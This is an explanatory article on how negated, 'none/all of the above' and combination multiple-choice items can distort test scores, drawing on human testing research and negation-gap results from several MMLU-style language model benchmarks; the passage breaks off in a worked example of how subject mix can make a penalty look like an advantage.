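# Negated and Combination Multiple-Choice Questions in Language Model Evaluation

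## What are negated and combination questions, and how could they distort a score?

A multiple-choice question comes with a fixed list of answers to pick from. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use the format to test models because a computer can mark the answers. A benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions for models, may contain thousands of these questions, and people rank models by the percentage each one gets right.

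The simplest multiple-choice questions ask for the one correct answer. Negated questions ask for the exception ("Which of the following is NOT ..."), and some questions offer "none of the above" or "all of the above" as an option. Combination questions list several statements and ask which set of them is correct. These last three forms test something besides knowledge of the subject, so a wrong answer has at least two possible explanations, which the score alone can't separate. The model may not have known the fact, or it may have known the fact but been confused by the question's form.

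In testing, an item is a question together with its answer options. The stem asks the question, the key is the option that earns credit, and the distractors are the other options. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in model benchmarks, applies these terms to language models. According to the paper, an item should test how well a model understands the question, recalls related facts and works out which option those facts support. Flaws in the item add noise unrelated to these skills.

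### One fact in six formats

Take the fact that a bat is a mammal, and write six items around it.

| Format | Stem | Options | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain item | Which of these animals is a mammal? | A. sparrow; B. bat; C. owl; D. duck | B |
| Negated item | Which of these animals is NOT a bird? | A. sparrow; B. bat; C. owl; D. duck | B |
| Item with a none-of-the-above option | Which of these animals is a bird? | A. bat; B. dragonfly; C. flying squirrel; D. none of the above | D |
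| Item with an all-of-the-above option | Which of these animals is a mammal? | A. bat; B. whale; C. horse; D. all of the above | D |
| Combination item | Which of these animals are mammals? 1. bat; 2. owl; 3. whale; 4. shark | A. 1, 2 and 3 only; B. 1 and 3 only; C. 2 and 4 only; D. 4 only; E. all four | B |
| Multiple-response item | Select every mammal. | A. bat; B. owl; C. whale; D. shark | A and C |

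The plain item needs little beyond the fact. The test-taker looks for the option that fits and gives its letter.

In the negated item, the test-taker has to notice the "NOT", reject options that meet the criterion instead of choosing them, remember to do this for all four options, and choose the one that remains. NBME (2021), an American organisation that develops questions for medical licensing exams, describes the task in its *Item-Writing Guide* as finding the least accurate option when the rest are accurate. It warns that if most items on a test are positive, people may miss an "except", even one in bold capitals.

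The bat example is unusual because the plain and negated stems share the same options and the same key. A more typical negated item would be "Each of these animals is a mammal EXCEPT", with the options bat, whale, horse and owl. The key is then owl, and bat is a distractor, so someone who knows that an owl is a bird can answer correctly without knowing whether a bat is a mammal. Rewriting a plain stem as a negated one therefore often changes which fact the item tests, as well as its wording.

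When "none of the above" is the correct answer, the test-taker has no good answer to recognise. If the question asks which animal is a bird, and the other options are a bat, a dragonfly and a flying squirrel, the test-taker must reject all three and be confident enough in those rejections to choose an option with no content of its own. Less work is needed when "none of the above" is only a distractor, because there is a good answer to find. NBME sees a further problem in questions that call for judgement. The correct answer normally has to be better only than the listed distractors, but with "none of the above" on the list, it also has to be better than every answer the writer left out. NBME's example is a question about a newborn with tremors, which lists four drugs and has "none of the above" as the correct answer. NBME would replace that option with a statement that no drug treatment is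 indicated, which at least commits the test-taker to a decision.

Moore, Costello and colleagues (2024), in *An Automatic Question Usability Evaluation Toolkit*, object that "none of the above" really only measures the ability to detect incorrect answers. That seems right for the bat item, since a person could earn credit by rejecting all three animals without being able to name a bird.

An all-of-the-above option requires test-takers to keep checking after they find a true option. Option A is true, since a bat is a mammal, but a test-taker who chooses it without reading further loses the point. The format also allows guessing from partial information, which Moore and colleagues criticize. A test-taker who is sure about the bat and the horse can infer D without knowing whether a whale is a mammal. The same item can therefore be harder than a plain one for test-takers who stop early, but easier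 for those who make this inference.

A combination item, known in the testing literature as type K, requires more steps. The test-taker must judge four statements, remember the judgements and find the letter for the right set. A single mistake in any step can make the whole answer wrong. The options in the table follow the answer code that NBME used for type K items before retiring the format. This code gives clues, because every option includes both statements 1 and 3 or neither, so judging one settles the other. Someone who knows that a shark is not a mammal can rule out C, D and E, and if they also know that an owl is not a mammal, only B is left. They can answer an item about bats correctly without knowing what a bat is. NBME counts this cueing among the format's flaws.

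The multiple-response item has no code, so it has no such leak. The test-taker must judge every option separately, the stem doesn't indicate how many are right, and under exact-match scoring only the complete set, A and C, earns credit. The test-taker must also decide how true an option has to be before it counts as true. This is not a problem in the bat example, but it is in NBME's example of a bad option, which states that patients with cystic fibrosis usually live into adulthood. Experts would not necessarily agree on that option, so the test-taker has to guess what the writer had in mind.

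### Three ways for format and score to go together

Whether any of these steps distorts a score depends on the construct, which is the knowledge or ability the test is meant to measure. ETS (2016), a large American testing organisation, gives an example in its *International Principles for the Fairness of Assessments*. An item asks for the number of metres in 1.8 kilometres. If the item is meant to measure multiplication, the conversion is an irrelevant barrier, and some people who could easily multiply 1.8 by 1,000 will fail. If it is meant to measure conversion between metric units, the conversion is the skill being tested. Likewise, coping with "NOT" is part of the construct on a test of careful reading but not on a test of zoology.

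A format effect is the change in score when test-makers ask for the same content in a different item format. The content must stay the same, but a benchmark's negated items usually differ from its plain ones in other ways besides format. Any of these other differences can be a confound, which is something other than the construct that varies with the score and that people can mistake for the construct.

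Suppose model X can correctly answer 80% of the questions on a test and model Y can correctly answer 70%, ignoring guessing for now.

Imagine first that negation costs every model 10 points. On a fully negated version X scores 70% and Y scores 60%. Both figures understate what the models know, and either model might miss a pass mark that it deserved to clear. Anyone who compares X's negated score with Y's plain score will also see a tie that does not exist. But X stays ahead of Y whenever the two take the same test. This is a uniform format effect, and it does not change a ranking by itself. (It can blur one, if it pushes every model down towards guessing, where small gaps are mostly luck.)

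Now suppose negation lowers X's score by 20 points, from 80% to 60%, and Y's by only 5, from 70% to 65%. Y then leads on the fully negated version. Most tests mix formats, so let *s* be the share of negated items. X scores 80 − 20*s* and Y scores 70 − 5*s*, so X's lead is 10 − 15*s*, which reaches zero when two-thirds of the items are negated. If Y had started at 79%, the lead would be 1 − 15*s* and would reach zero with only one negated item in fifteen. An uneven format effect changes the ranking once the share of affected items, multiplied by the difference between the two models' score drops, exceeds the original lead.

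ETS makes the same distinction for human test-takers. Irrelevant content makes a test less valid, and if it affects some groups more than others, it also makes the test less fair. There is reason to expect uneven effects among models too. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of whether model benchmarks measure what their makers intend, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn that complex instructions can lower weaker models' scores disproportionately. They advise testing the ability to handle the format separately from the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

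A gap between negated and plain items may also come entirely from their subject matter. Suppose half of a medical test covers common diseases and half covers rare ones, and a model gets 90% right on the common diseases and 60% on the rare ones, however the items are phrased. If the test's writers happened to use "EXCEPT" mostly for rare diseases, so that these make up 80% of the negated items and 20% of the plain ones, the model will score 66% on the negated items and 84% on the plain ones. Negation caused none of this 18-point gap. Conversely, if negated items tend to cover easier material, a real penalty for negation may not show up in the scores.

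A confound between question format and subject matter doesn't change the ranking on the whole test, since each model still gets credit for what it knows. It becomes a problem when an analyst separates the questions by format. If most questions about rare diseases are negated, removing the negated questions also removes most of the questions on rare diseases. A model that is strong on rare diseases could then drop in the ranking, and the analyst might attribute the drop to the format when it came from the subject.

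Two standard statistics describe an item's performance. Difficulty is how often test-takers miss the item, though testers usually report the percentage who get it right. Discrimination is how well the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Testers commonly measure it as the correlation between success on the item and the score on the whole test. NBME notes that a correlation near or below zero may mean that the item measures a different construct from the rest of the test. Someone may also have entered the wrong answer key.

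### Chance scores and how to correct for them

Formats also differ in how much a test-taker can earn by guessing. The chance score is the score to expect from picking at random: 50% with two options, 25% with four. Raw scores from formats with different chance scores are not comparable, and the usual remedy is the correction

(*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *a* is accuracy and *c* is the chance score. The reasoning behind it is short. Suppose a test-taker knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Accuracy is then *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, and solving for *k* gives the formula. A model that guesses throughout gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1. An accuracy of 60% on two-option items becomes (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 20%. The same 60% on four-option items becomes (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 47%.

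School testing had this correction long before language models existed. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives it as *R* − *W*/(*C* − 1), where *R* is the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong answers and *C* the number of choices per item. On a 50-item test with five choices per item, a person with 25 right answers, 12 wrong and 13 blank scores 25 − 12/4 = 22. When nobody leaves a blank, dividing this score by the number of items gives the formula above. Frary points out that the correction then only rescales scores linearly, which lowers them but leaves everyone in the same order.

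That no longer holds on a test that mixes items with different numbers of options, where the evaluator has to correct the score item by item. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of options. A wrong answer therefore scores −1 on a two-option item and −1/3 on a four-option item. Two models with the same number of wrong answers can rank differently, depending on which items they missed.

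Correcting scores for guessing is now common in model evaluation. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, the documentation for a public leaderboard of language models, describes subtracting the random-guess baseline and rescaling every task to 0–100. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to how often a model's judgements agree with its own answers. Because raw agreement rates depend on the test's structure as well as the model's behaviour, it sets a separate baseline for each test, such as one in five for a five-option version with "none of the above".

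Random guessing succeeds much less often under exact-match scoring than when picking one option. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025), which tests models that take images as well as text, splits five-option items into five yes/no questions and gives credit only when all five answers are right. This lowers the chance score from 20% to 0.5⁵, or about 3%. For the multiple-response bat item, tossing a coin for each of the four options succeeds one time in sixteen, or about 6%. Corrected for chance, 60% accuracy on such items becomes about 57%, ten points more than the same accuracy on plain four-option items. The chance score depends on the assumed guessing method, and a guesser who always selects at least one option succeeds one time in fifteen.

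Of the extra steps on the list, the correction deals only with blind guessing, and even there its model of the test-taker is crude. In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, the psychometrician Frederic Lord (1974) called the assumption that people either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". The assumption leaves out partial knowledge. In one of Frary's examples, a person knows none of the answers to 15 four-choice items but can rule out one wrong choice from each. Guessing among the remaining three should give 5 right and 10 wrong answers, for a corrected score of 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points rather than zero.

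Misreading a negation also violates the assumption, but in the opposite direction. A test-taker who knows every animal on the list but overlooks the "NOT" will choose the sparrow, the owl or the duck, and never the bat. On a whole test of such items, their accuracy would be 0%, which the formula converts to −33%, below the score expected from random guessing.

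## What does research on human tests say about these formats?

Much of what teachers learned from writing multiple-choice items became rules in textbooks. In 1989 two testing specialists, Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing, gathered these rules into one list. Pachai, in *Evaluating the use of ‘none of the above’ in multiple choice testing*, counts 43 recommendations from 46 textbook passages, including advice to avoid negated stems, "none of the above" and combination items. Chiavaroli (2017), in *Negatively-Worded Multiple Choice Questions*, reports that 31 of 35 textbook authors opposed negation.

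The textbook authors had little research to draw on, though. *Advances in Item Design* traces most knowledge of item writing to personal experience and the advice of mentors. In *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002) checked their revised list of 31 guidelines against 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews published since 1990. Downing (2005) summarises the results for these formats in *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students*. The review advised against negated stems, and most textbook authors advised against "all of the above". The textbooks disagreed about "none of the above" and the research on it was mixed, so the review recommended that only highly experienced writers use it.

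Tarrant, Knierim and colleagues (2006), in *The frequency of item writing flaws in multiple-choice questions*, turned the guidance into a checklist that other researchers have widely adopted. They began with 32 common guidelines, looked for violations in 250 items from a nursing department in Hong Kong, and kept the 19 rules that those items broke. They then checked all 2,770 items from five years of the department's tests and found at least one flaw in 46.2% of them. A rule is therefore on the list because teachers break it, which doesn't show that breaking it does measurable harm. (Balepur and colleagues have since applied the 19 rules to benchmarks for language models.)

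| Format | Reason Tarrant and colleagues give for avoiding it | Share of the 2,770 items |
|---|---|---|
| Negated stem | It is a poor test of what students actually know, and it can confuse them | 6.9% |
| All-of-the-above option | Two true options give it away, and one false option rules it out | 1.8% |
| None-of-the-above option | It measures only the ability to detect wrong answers, and the writer must be sure that no exception makes another option right | 1.0% |
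| Combination item | Students can rule out every set that contains a statement they know to be false, or pick the statements that appear most often | 0.3% |

Experimental support for these four rules doesn't always match expert agreement. It does for combination items, on which Downing describes the research as extensive and generally unfavourable. He calls the findings on negated stems mixed, despite the near-consensus among textbook authors. The findings on the other two options are also mixed.

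### How partial knowledge gives answers away

Some of the reasons in the table can be checked by logic alone. In the earlier item with the options A. bat, B. whale, C. horse and D. all of the above, a student who recognises any two of the animals as mammals can settle on D. A student who is sure only about the bat can still rule out B and C, because neither could be the single correct answer if A is also true. That leaves A and D, so the chance of guessing correctly rises from one in four to one in two. Recognising a false option helps just as much. If the writer replaced the bat with a sparrow, a student who knew that a sparrow is a bird could rule out both A and D.

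The classic answer code for combination items (A = 1, 2 and 3; B = 1 and 3; C = 2 and 4; D = 4 only; E = all four) gives students more clues. Suppose an item asks which planets have rings and lists (1) Saturn, (2) Mars, (3) Neptune and (4) Venus. Saturn has rings, which leaves A, B and E. Mars has none, which removes A and E. A student can therefore choose B and earn full credit without knowing anything about Neptune or Venus.

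Four statements can be true or false in 16 different ways, but the code allows only five. Since statements 1 and 3 are always both true or both false, a test-taker needs to judge only 1 and 2 when the correct answer is B, C or D. If 1 and 2 are both true, the test-taker also needs to judge statement 4 to choose between A and E.

The other trick in the table, picking the statements that appear most often, fails on the classic code because each statement appears in three of the five options. It can work on option sets that teachers write themselves, since Tarrant and colleagues observe that question writers tend to repeat the correct statements across the options.

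Negated items also reward incomplete knowledge, since recognising the one exception is enough. Chiavaroli concedes that plain items have a similar weakness, because someone who recognises the right answer need not know that the others are wrong. He considers it more telling that a student can often answer a good plain item with the options covered, whereas nobody can do that with a negated item, because there is no way to predict which false statement the writer has chosen.

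Flaws can also combine. One item in Downing's study asks which effect will NOT occur after a dose of chlorpheniramine, an antihistamine. The options are dry mouth, sedation, reduced stomach acid, drowsiness and "all of the above". A student who knows only that the drug makes people sleepy can eliminate three of the five.

### Negated stems

Experiments and exam records give mixed results on whether negation makes items harder in general. In a 1993 comparison cited by Chiavaroli, Tamir found that negated items were harder than positive ones when they required higher-level reasoning, but found no difference on simpler items. Tamir attributed the added difficulty to extra processing steps. Harasym and colleagues (1992) reported several studies in which negated items were harder, but they doubted the results because the positive versions used different wording.

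Measurement Research Associates found a much larger gap on a set of 138 items. Half of the items had negated stems or asked candidates to judge several true/false statements, and the other half had neither flaw. 37% of candidates passed the flawed half, compared with 71% for the other half. However, the two halves asked about different things, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of negation from that of the true/false format.

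*The Effective Use of Negative Stems and “All of the Above”*, by contrast, found that negated items did not differ from positive ones in difficulty or discrimination. It analysed 545 items that one teacher used in college science courses. The teacher concludes that negated stems can work if the writer takes extra care over detail. Since the result may depend on that care, it is hard to generalise from one person's items. The analysis also compares averages over different facts, so it could have missed added difficulty from negation if the negated items covered easier material.

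Chiavaroli reports a similar result from a medical exam that 292 first-year students took. The exam had 100 items, including 41 negated ones presented in blocks. Students got 77.4% of the negated items right and 76.8% of the positive ones. Average discrimination was 0.27 for both types of item, but 29% of the negated items fell below 0.20, a conventional minimum, compared with 19% of the positive items.

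*Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* (Pham, Besanko and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to a controlled test, and it found higher scores on negated items. The researchers wrote pairs of items with matched content, one flawed and one not, and gave 263 medical students a mock exam in which each student saw only one item from each pair. They had predicted that negation would lower scores, but students averaged 60.7% on the negated items and 50.3% on their positive counterparts.

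That ten-point gain is statistically significant when generalizing to other students taking the same items, but not when generalizing to other items (*p* = 0.36), because only eight pairs tested negation. Students also assigned themselves to the two papers by surname and knew what the study was about. So the experiment shows that negated items can be easier, but gives little idea of how often they are.

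A likely explanation is how people write negated questions. Three plausible wrong answers are hard to invent, but with a negated stem the writer can use true statements as the distractors and make up only one false statement as the key. Tarrant and colleagues point out that, to avoid disputes, the writer often makes that statement so plainly false that students spot it at once. The negation then adds a step while the content becomes easier, and the score reflects both effects.

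Chiavaroli argues that the harm from negative wording shows up in which students get an item wrong, rather than in average scores. One exam question asked which statement about muscle injury was "NOT CORRECT". It was fairly easy, and 77% of students answered it correctly in two different years. Yet its discrimination was only 0.07 and 0.06, which means that strong students did hardly better on it than weak ones. The top student in the second year scored 99 out of 100 and missed only this item.

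His second example, from an exam for optometrists, asked which eye condition was "LEAST likely" to benefit from tinted lenses. Of the 72 candidates, 69% chose the correct answer, but on average they did worse on the rest of the exam than those who got the item wrong (the discrimination was −0.27). The 17% who chose retinitis pigmentosa, a condition for which tinted lenses are especially suitable, did better than average. The most plausible explanation is that some of the best candidates lost track of the word "LEAST", despite the capitals, and answered the question an optometrist would normally ask.

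Chiavaroli's examples are good evidence that some students overlook the negation, but poor evidence of how often, and he doesn't claim otherwise. He chose them because their statistics looked odd, 17% of 72 is only about a dozen people, and nobody asked them what they were thinking. He also notes that weaker students who overlook the negation would go undetected, because wrong answers from them are expected.

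Negation also adds to the reading load, which Chiavaroli expects to affect non-native speakers of English more than native speakers. Such an uneven format effect could change a ranking. Like Tarrant and colleagues, he recommends asking directly about what the examiner wants to test. For example, an examiner who wants to know whether students can recognise a dangerous prescription can ask which drug is contraindicated.

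### "None of the above" and "all of the above"

Items are much harder when "none of the above" is the correct answer. In an experiment reported in *The "None of the Above" Option in Multiple-Choice Testing* (DiBattista, Sinnige-Egger and Fortuna, 2014), students' mean score fell by almost a third, from 0.614 to 0.418, when it was the correct answer.

The option seems to matter less when it is a distractor. Pham and colleagues used "none of the above" or "all of the above" as one of four wrong options in ten of their items. Students averaged 49.4% on these items and 51.8% on matched items without either option, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers pooled the results for the two options, so effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

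It makes sense that "none of the above" makes an item somewhat harder even when it is the wrong answer. On a plain four-option item, a student who can rule out three options has the answer, even without recognising it. If "none of the above" replaces one of the distractors, a student who rules out the other two must still know whether the remaining answer is right. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, a mathematical analysis of idealised tests, concludes that the option makes items harder than regular items with the same content, and notes that nearly all published experiments agree.

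A harder item is not necessarily a worse one, and the evidence that "none of the above" lowers item quality is weak. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* summarises conflicting studies. One found that the option reduced discrimination, while another, covering 20 college-level tests, found that items with it were slightly harder but about equally discriminating. In *Which role play distractors in multiple-choice items*, 128 students each took one of three versions of a test, with "none of the above" as the key, as a distractor or absent. The option raised difficulty but had no significant effect on discrimination or reliability (the consistency of a test's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1). Rich and Johanson (1990), in *An Item-Level Analysis of "None of the Above"*, found slightly higher reliability with the option (.865) than without it (.828).

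These statistics can miss wrong calculations that still lead to the correct option. Suppose an item asks for 17 × 6 and offers 92, 96, 112 and "none of the above". The answer is 102, so the last option is correct. A student who calculates 108 will also find no match, choose "none of the above" and earn full credit.

"All of the above" should help students when it is the key, because they can infer it from partial knowledge. Pham and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Harasym and colleagues in which students who recognised two or more correct options chose "all of the above" on that basis. This raised their scores and made the scores less reliable and less valid. The analysis of 545 science items fits this pattern. Overall, items with the option were no harder or easier than items without it, but they were significantly harder when the option was a distractor than when it was the key. Students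 who tend to pick "all of the above" when in doubt would produce that result, since they would gain marks when it is the key and lose them when it is a distractor.

Andrew Butler, a psychologist who studies how tests help people learn, advises teachers never to use either option, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *For better multiple-choice tests, avoid tricky questions, study finds* (2018). The evidence on difficulty supports a narrower conclusion, that a score on such items can't be interpreted without knowing how often the option was the correct answer.

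### Combination items

Research is most consistently critical of combination items. Downing cites a 1993 review by Albanese and a 1989 study by Dawson-Saunders and colleagues as showing that these items generally harm the statistical quality of tests. Their effect on difficulty is less clear. Tarrant and colleagues object that students can guess the answers, whereas *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, a study of veterinary exams, lists the format among the flaws that make items harder than intended.

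Both can be true for different students. In the earlier item about planets with rings, a student who knows about Saturn and Mars but nothing about Neptune or Venus can infer B and get full credit. Another student knows that Saturn and Neptune have rings and that Venus has none, but wrongly believes that Mars has them too. This student chooses A and gets no credit, despite judging three of the four planets correctly.

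If the examiner marked each planet as a separate true/false question, the second student would score three out of four. The first could expect the same score, with two points from knowledge and, on average, one from guessing. The combination format instead gives one student full marks and the other zero.

### Exams that mix several flaws

Much of the research groups these formats with other flaws, such as vague wording or a correct answer that is longer than the rest. The most cited figures come from Downing, who had three judges sort the 219 items of four medical school exams into flawed and standard ones without seeing how students had done on them. They found flaws in 100. The flawed items were harder than the standard ones on three of the exams, by 4, 7 and 15 percentage points, and no different on the fourth.

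Downing then worked out who would have passed on each set of items alone. Of 749 exam results, 646 (86%) were passes on the standard items and 574 (77%) were passes on the flawed ones. (The abstract's 53% and 47% are shares of all passes combined, not pass rates.) In 102 cases a student passed on the standard items but failed on the flawed ones, and in 30 cases the reverse happened. Downing concludes that as many as 10–15% of students may have wrongly failed because of flawed items.

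The data don't fully support that conclusion, particularly for the formats discussed here. The flawed and standard items tested different facts, so differences in content may explain some of the gap. Also, 62 of the 72 lost passes came from one exam. On that exam, 23 of the 28 flawed items had an unfocused stem, one that doesn't pose a clear question, and only four had a negated stem. On the exam where flaws made no difference, ten of the 19 flawed items were negated.

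Schmucker and Moore (2025), in *The Impact of Item-Writing Flaws on Difficulty and Discrimination*, had enough data to estimate the effect of each flaw separately. They used software to apply the 19 rules to 7,126 science and mathematics items from an online learning platform, where 448,000 school students had supplied answers. They estimated each item's statistics with item response theory, which models the probability that a student answers correctly as

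1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*θ* − *δ*))),

where *θ* is the student's ability, *δ* the item's difficulty and *α* its discrimination. A student whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and a larger *α* means that this chance rises more steeply with ability.

With the other flaws held constant, difficulty was 0.413 higher for items with negative wording and 0.364 lower for items with "all of the above". For an item with *α* = 1, these shifts would change a student's chance of success from 50% to about 40% and 59% respectively. Both flaws were also associated with lower discrimination, most clearly in mathematics. But the study is observational, and all 19 flaws together explained only about 12% of the variation in difficulty in a linear model, or 22% in the best non-linear one. Difficulty depends mostly on other factors, chiefly the knowledge an item requires, which may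 differ between negated and positive items.

Flaws that push scores in opposite directions can cancel out when researchers only count them. Moore's *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design* (2026) therefore sorts the 19 flaws into three groups: those that hint at the answer, those that confuse, and those that change the structure of the task. It classes negated stems as confusing, and combination items, "all of the above" and "none of the above" as structural. Across 1,230 items from medical licensing exams, primary school mathematics and a university database course, people took 14–29% longer on items with a confusing flaw. Structural flaws had no significant effect on time.

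We can't conclude much about any single format from either result. The confusing group also includes ambiguous wording and unfocused stems, which were far more common than negation in the mathematics and database items, so we can't attribute the extra time to the word "not". The structural group combines eight different flaws whose effects could cancel out, which is the problem Moore set out to avoid.

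### What carries over to language models

A model can use the clues in the options just as a student can. If it knows about Saturn and Mars, it can infer B, and if it recognizes two of the options as mammals, it can answer the "all of the above" item. Item writers' habits can also affect models' scores, because models usually answer questions that people wrote. If writers make the false statement in a negated item too obvious, a model may also find it easy to spot, and its score may then hide a real difficulty with negation. Whether "none of the above" is the key or a distractor is also a feature of the item, so it is worth separating the two cases when testing models.

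The size of these effects in students doesn't predict their size in language models. The drop from 0.614 to 0.418, for example, was measured in particular students on a particular test. Some of the proposed causes don't apply to models either. Students get tired, run short of time and become anxious, and they have to hold a negated question in limited working memory while they check each option. An evaluator can give a model each item separately, with the whole stem available throughout.

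Unlike a hurried student, a model can't skip the word "not", because it processes the whole question. If it answers as if the word were missing, the cause has to lie in how it processes the sentence. The optometry exam suggests one possible cause that doesn't depend on fatigue or haste. The candidates who chose retinitis pigmentosa seem to have relied on a well-learned link between a treatment and the condition it suits. A model that has learned the same link could choose the same wrong answer, and it might be more likely to do so the better it knows the subject.

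## Do models score lower on negated questions in existing benchmarks?

An easy way to look for an effect of negation is to split an existing benchmark's questions into negated ones and the rest, then compare a model's scores on the two groups. Researchers have done this with four benchmarks modelled on MMLU, a widely used English test of 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. MMLU draws on American exams, so researchers elsewhere have built counterparts from exams in their own languages. Models mostly scored lower on the negated questions in Chinese, Sinhala and Arabic, but higher on them in Korean.

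### Lower scores in Chinese, Sinhala and Arabic

*CMMLU* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has more than 11,500 four-option questions in Chinese on 67 subjects. Its developers searched the questions for negation words and found them in about 10.7%. They tested models with no worked examples in the prompt and again with five. In the table, a minus sign means the model did worse on negated questions.

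| Model | Negated, no examples | Other, no examples | Gap, no examples | Gap, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.7% | 69.1% | +1.6 | +0.9 |
| ChatGPT | 52.3% | 53.6% | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 22.9% | 36.5% | −13.6 | −3.1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 24.2% | 37.3% | −13.1 | −9.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 28.2% | 37.9% | −9.7 | −4.3 |
| Baichuan-13B-Base | 47.8% | 55.5% | −7.6 | −4.8 |
| Baichuan2-13B-Base | 59.5% | 62.0% | −2.4 | −1.0 |
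| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | 58.6% | 60.6% | −2.0 | −3.9 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 34.0% | 41.6% | −7.6 | −6.9 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 51.2% | 51.9% | −0.7 | 0.0 |

These models all date from 2023 or earlier, and the weakest had the largest gaps. Without examples, LLaMA-65B and LLaMA2-13B did no better on negated questions than random guessing, which would score 25%. With five examples, LLaMA-65B's gap fell from 13.6 points to 3.1. The questions were the same both times, so their subject matter can't explain the change, and much of the original gap probably came from how the model handled the task.

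Within a model family, newer versions had smaller gaps. When prompts included no examples, the gap fell from 7.6 points in the first version to 2.4 in the second for Baichuan's base model, and from 7.6 to 0.7 for ChatGLM. Li and colleagues credit better training data and fine-tuning. Another possible explanation is that the newer versions learned more about the subjects in which negated questions are common.

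GPT-4's slightly higher score on negated questions is consistent with no difference, because with roughly 1,240 such questions, the margin of error on the gap is nearly three points either way. The same is true of ChatGPT's slightly lower score.

Models released a year later still had trouble with negated questions in Sinhala, one of Sri Lanka's two official languages. *SinhalaMMLU* (Pramodya, Nelki and colleagues, 2025) has 7,044 questions from the country's secondary school exams. Its developers found the negated ones by searching for four phrases that mean "wrong", "false" or "not compatible". All six models compared scored lower on negated questions than on the rest, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58.4% versus 67.7%), Claude 3 Haiku (32.7% versus 42.4%), Qwen2.5-72B (25.3% versus 41.8%), Qwen2.5-32B (24.5% versus 37.1%) and Llama 3.1 70B (22.5% versus 26.0%).

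The sixth model, GPT-4o, scored 59.6% and 62.9%, and Pramodya and colleagues describe it as the only model whose performance stayed robust. The evidence for this is weak because the published percentages fit about 245 negated questions, or 3.5% of the benchmark, which gives a margin of error of about six points. GPT-4o's real loss could be zero or as large as the nine points that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost. GPT-4o answered about three more negated questions correctly than Claude did.

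Both of these splits pool all subjects. *ArabicMMLU* (Koto, Li and colleagues, 2024), a set of 14,575 questions mostly from school exams in Arabic-speaking countries, reports results by subject, so at least negated geography questions are compared with other geography questions. Its developers searched for words such as "no", "not" and "without", leaving out one common negation word because it can also mean "what". They found 816 negated questions, or 5.6% of the total. They checked 100 by hand, and the search was right more than 95% of the time. The table shows scores for the three subjects with the most negation, first on other questions and then on negated ones.

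| Subject (share negated) | BLOOMZ (7B) | AceGPT-chat (13B) | Jais-chat (30B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography (8.0%) | 42.8% → 42.2% | 48.7% → 53.2% | 56.9% → 48.6% |
| Biology (6.7%) | 35.2% → 31.6% | 37.7% → 35.8% | 47.0% → 43.2% |
| Economics (13.3%) | 52.5% → 37.7% | 50.1% → 51.9% | 60.4% → 54.5% |

Scores fell in seven of the nine comparisons. In geography, only AceGPT-chat did better on negated questions, and Jais-chat lost more than eight points, although Koto and colleagues write that the models did better in that subject. The samples are again small. The percentages are consistent with about 77 negated questions in economics, 95 in biology and 109 in geography, so the margins of error are 10 to 12 points. Only BLOOMZ's 14.8-point drop in economics exceeds them, and because it is the largest of nine differences, it may be partly due to chance.

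A search for negation words also finds questions that don't ask for an exception or a false statement, such as "What happens to a plant that gets no water?" If many such questions end up in the negated group, the two groups become more alike and a real penalty looks smaller. The Arabic word list is more likely to pick up such questions than the Sinhala one, because the Sinhala list's "wrong" and "false" usually signal a request for the false option.

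### Higher scores in Korean

On *KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the largest of the four benchmarks, all six models compared instead scored higher on the negated questions, five of them by a wide margin. The test set has 35,030 questions on 45 subjects, mostly from Korean exams for professional licences.

| Model | Negated | Other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.53% | 57.88% | +7.65 |
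| Gemini Pro | 55.05% | 48.63% | +6.42 |
| Qwen-72B | 53.57% | 48.82% | +4.75 |
| Yi-34B | 47.26% | 42.43% | +4.83 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.61% | 40.39% | +5.22 |
| Llama-2-70B | 40.20% | 40.08% | +0.12 |

A gap like GPT-4's is too large to be due to chance. At least 19% of the questions in every broad category of the test contain negation. That makes more than 6,000 negated questions, so the margin of error is only slightly more than one point.

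Son and colleagues attribute the higher scores on negated Korean questions to the questions' content rather than to negation. Negation is more common in questions that ask for facts, which models generally answer more accurately than questions that require a procedure, such as a calculation. In the humanities and social sciences, 46% of the questions are negated, compared with 21% in science and technology subjects and 19% in applied science. The share is 10% in electrical engineering and zero in mathematics, the hardest subject for most models, so all of the mathematics questions are in the non-negated group.

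### How a penalty can look like an advantage

Differences in content can do more than hide a penalty. Suppose a test has 1,000 history questions, 400 of them negated, and 1,000 mathematics questions, 100 of them negated. Suppose also that negation lowers a model's score by five points in each subject.

| Subject | Negated | Other |
|---|---|---|
| History | 300 of 400 (75%) | 480 of 600 (80%) |
| Mathematics | 35 of 100 (35%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
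| Both | 335 of 500 (67%) | 840 of 1,500 (56%) |

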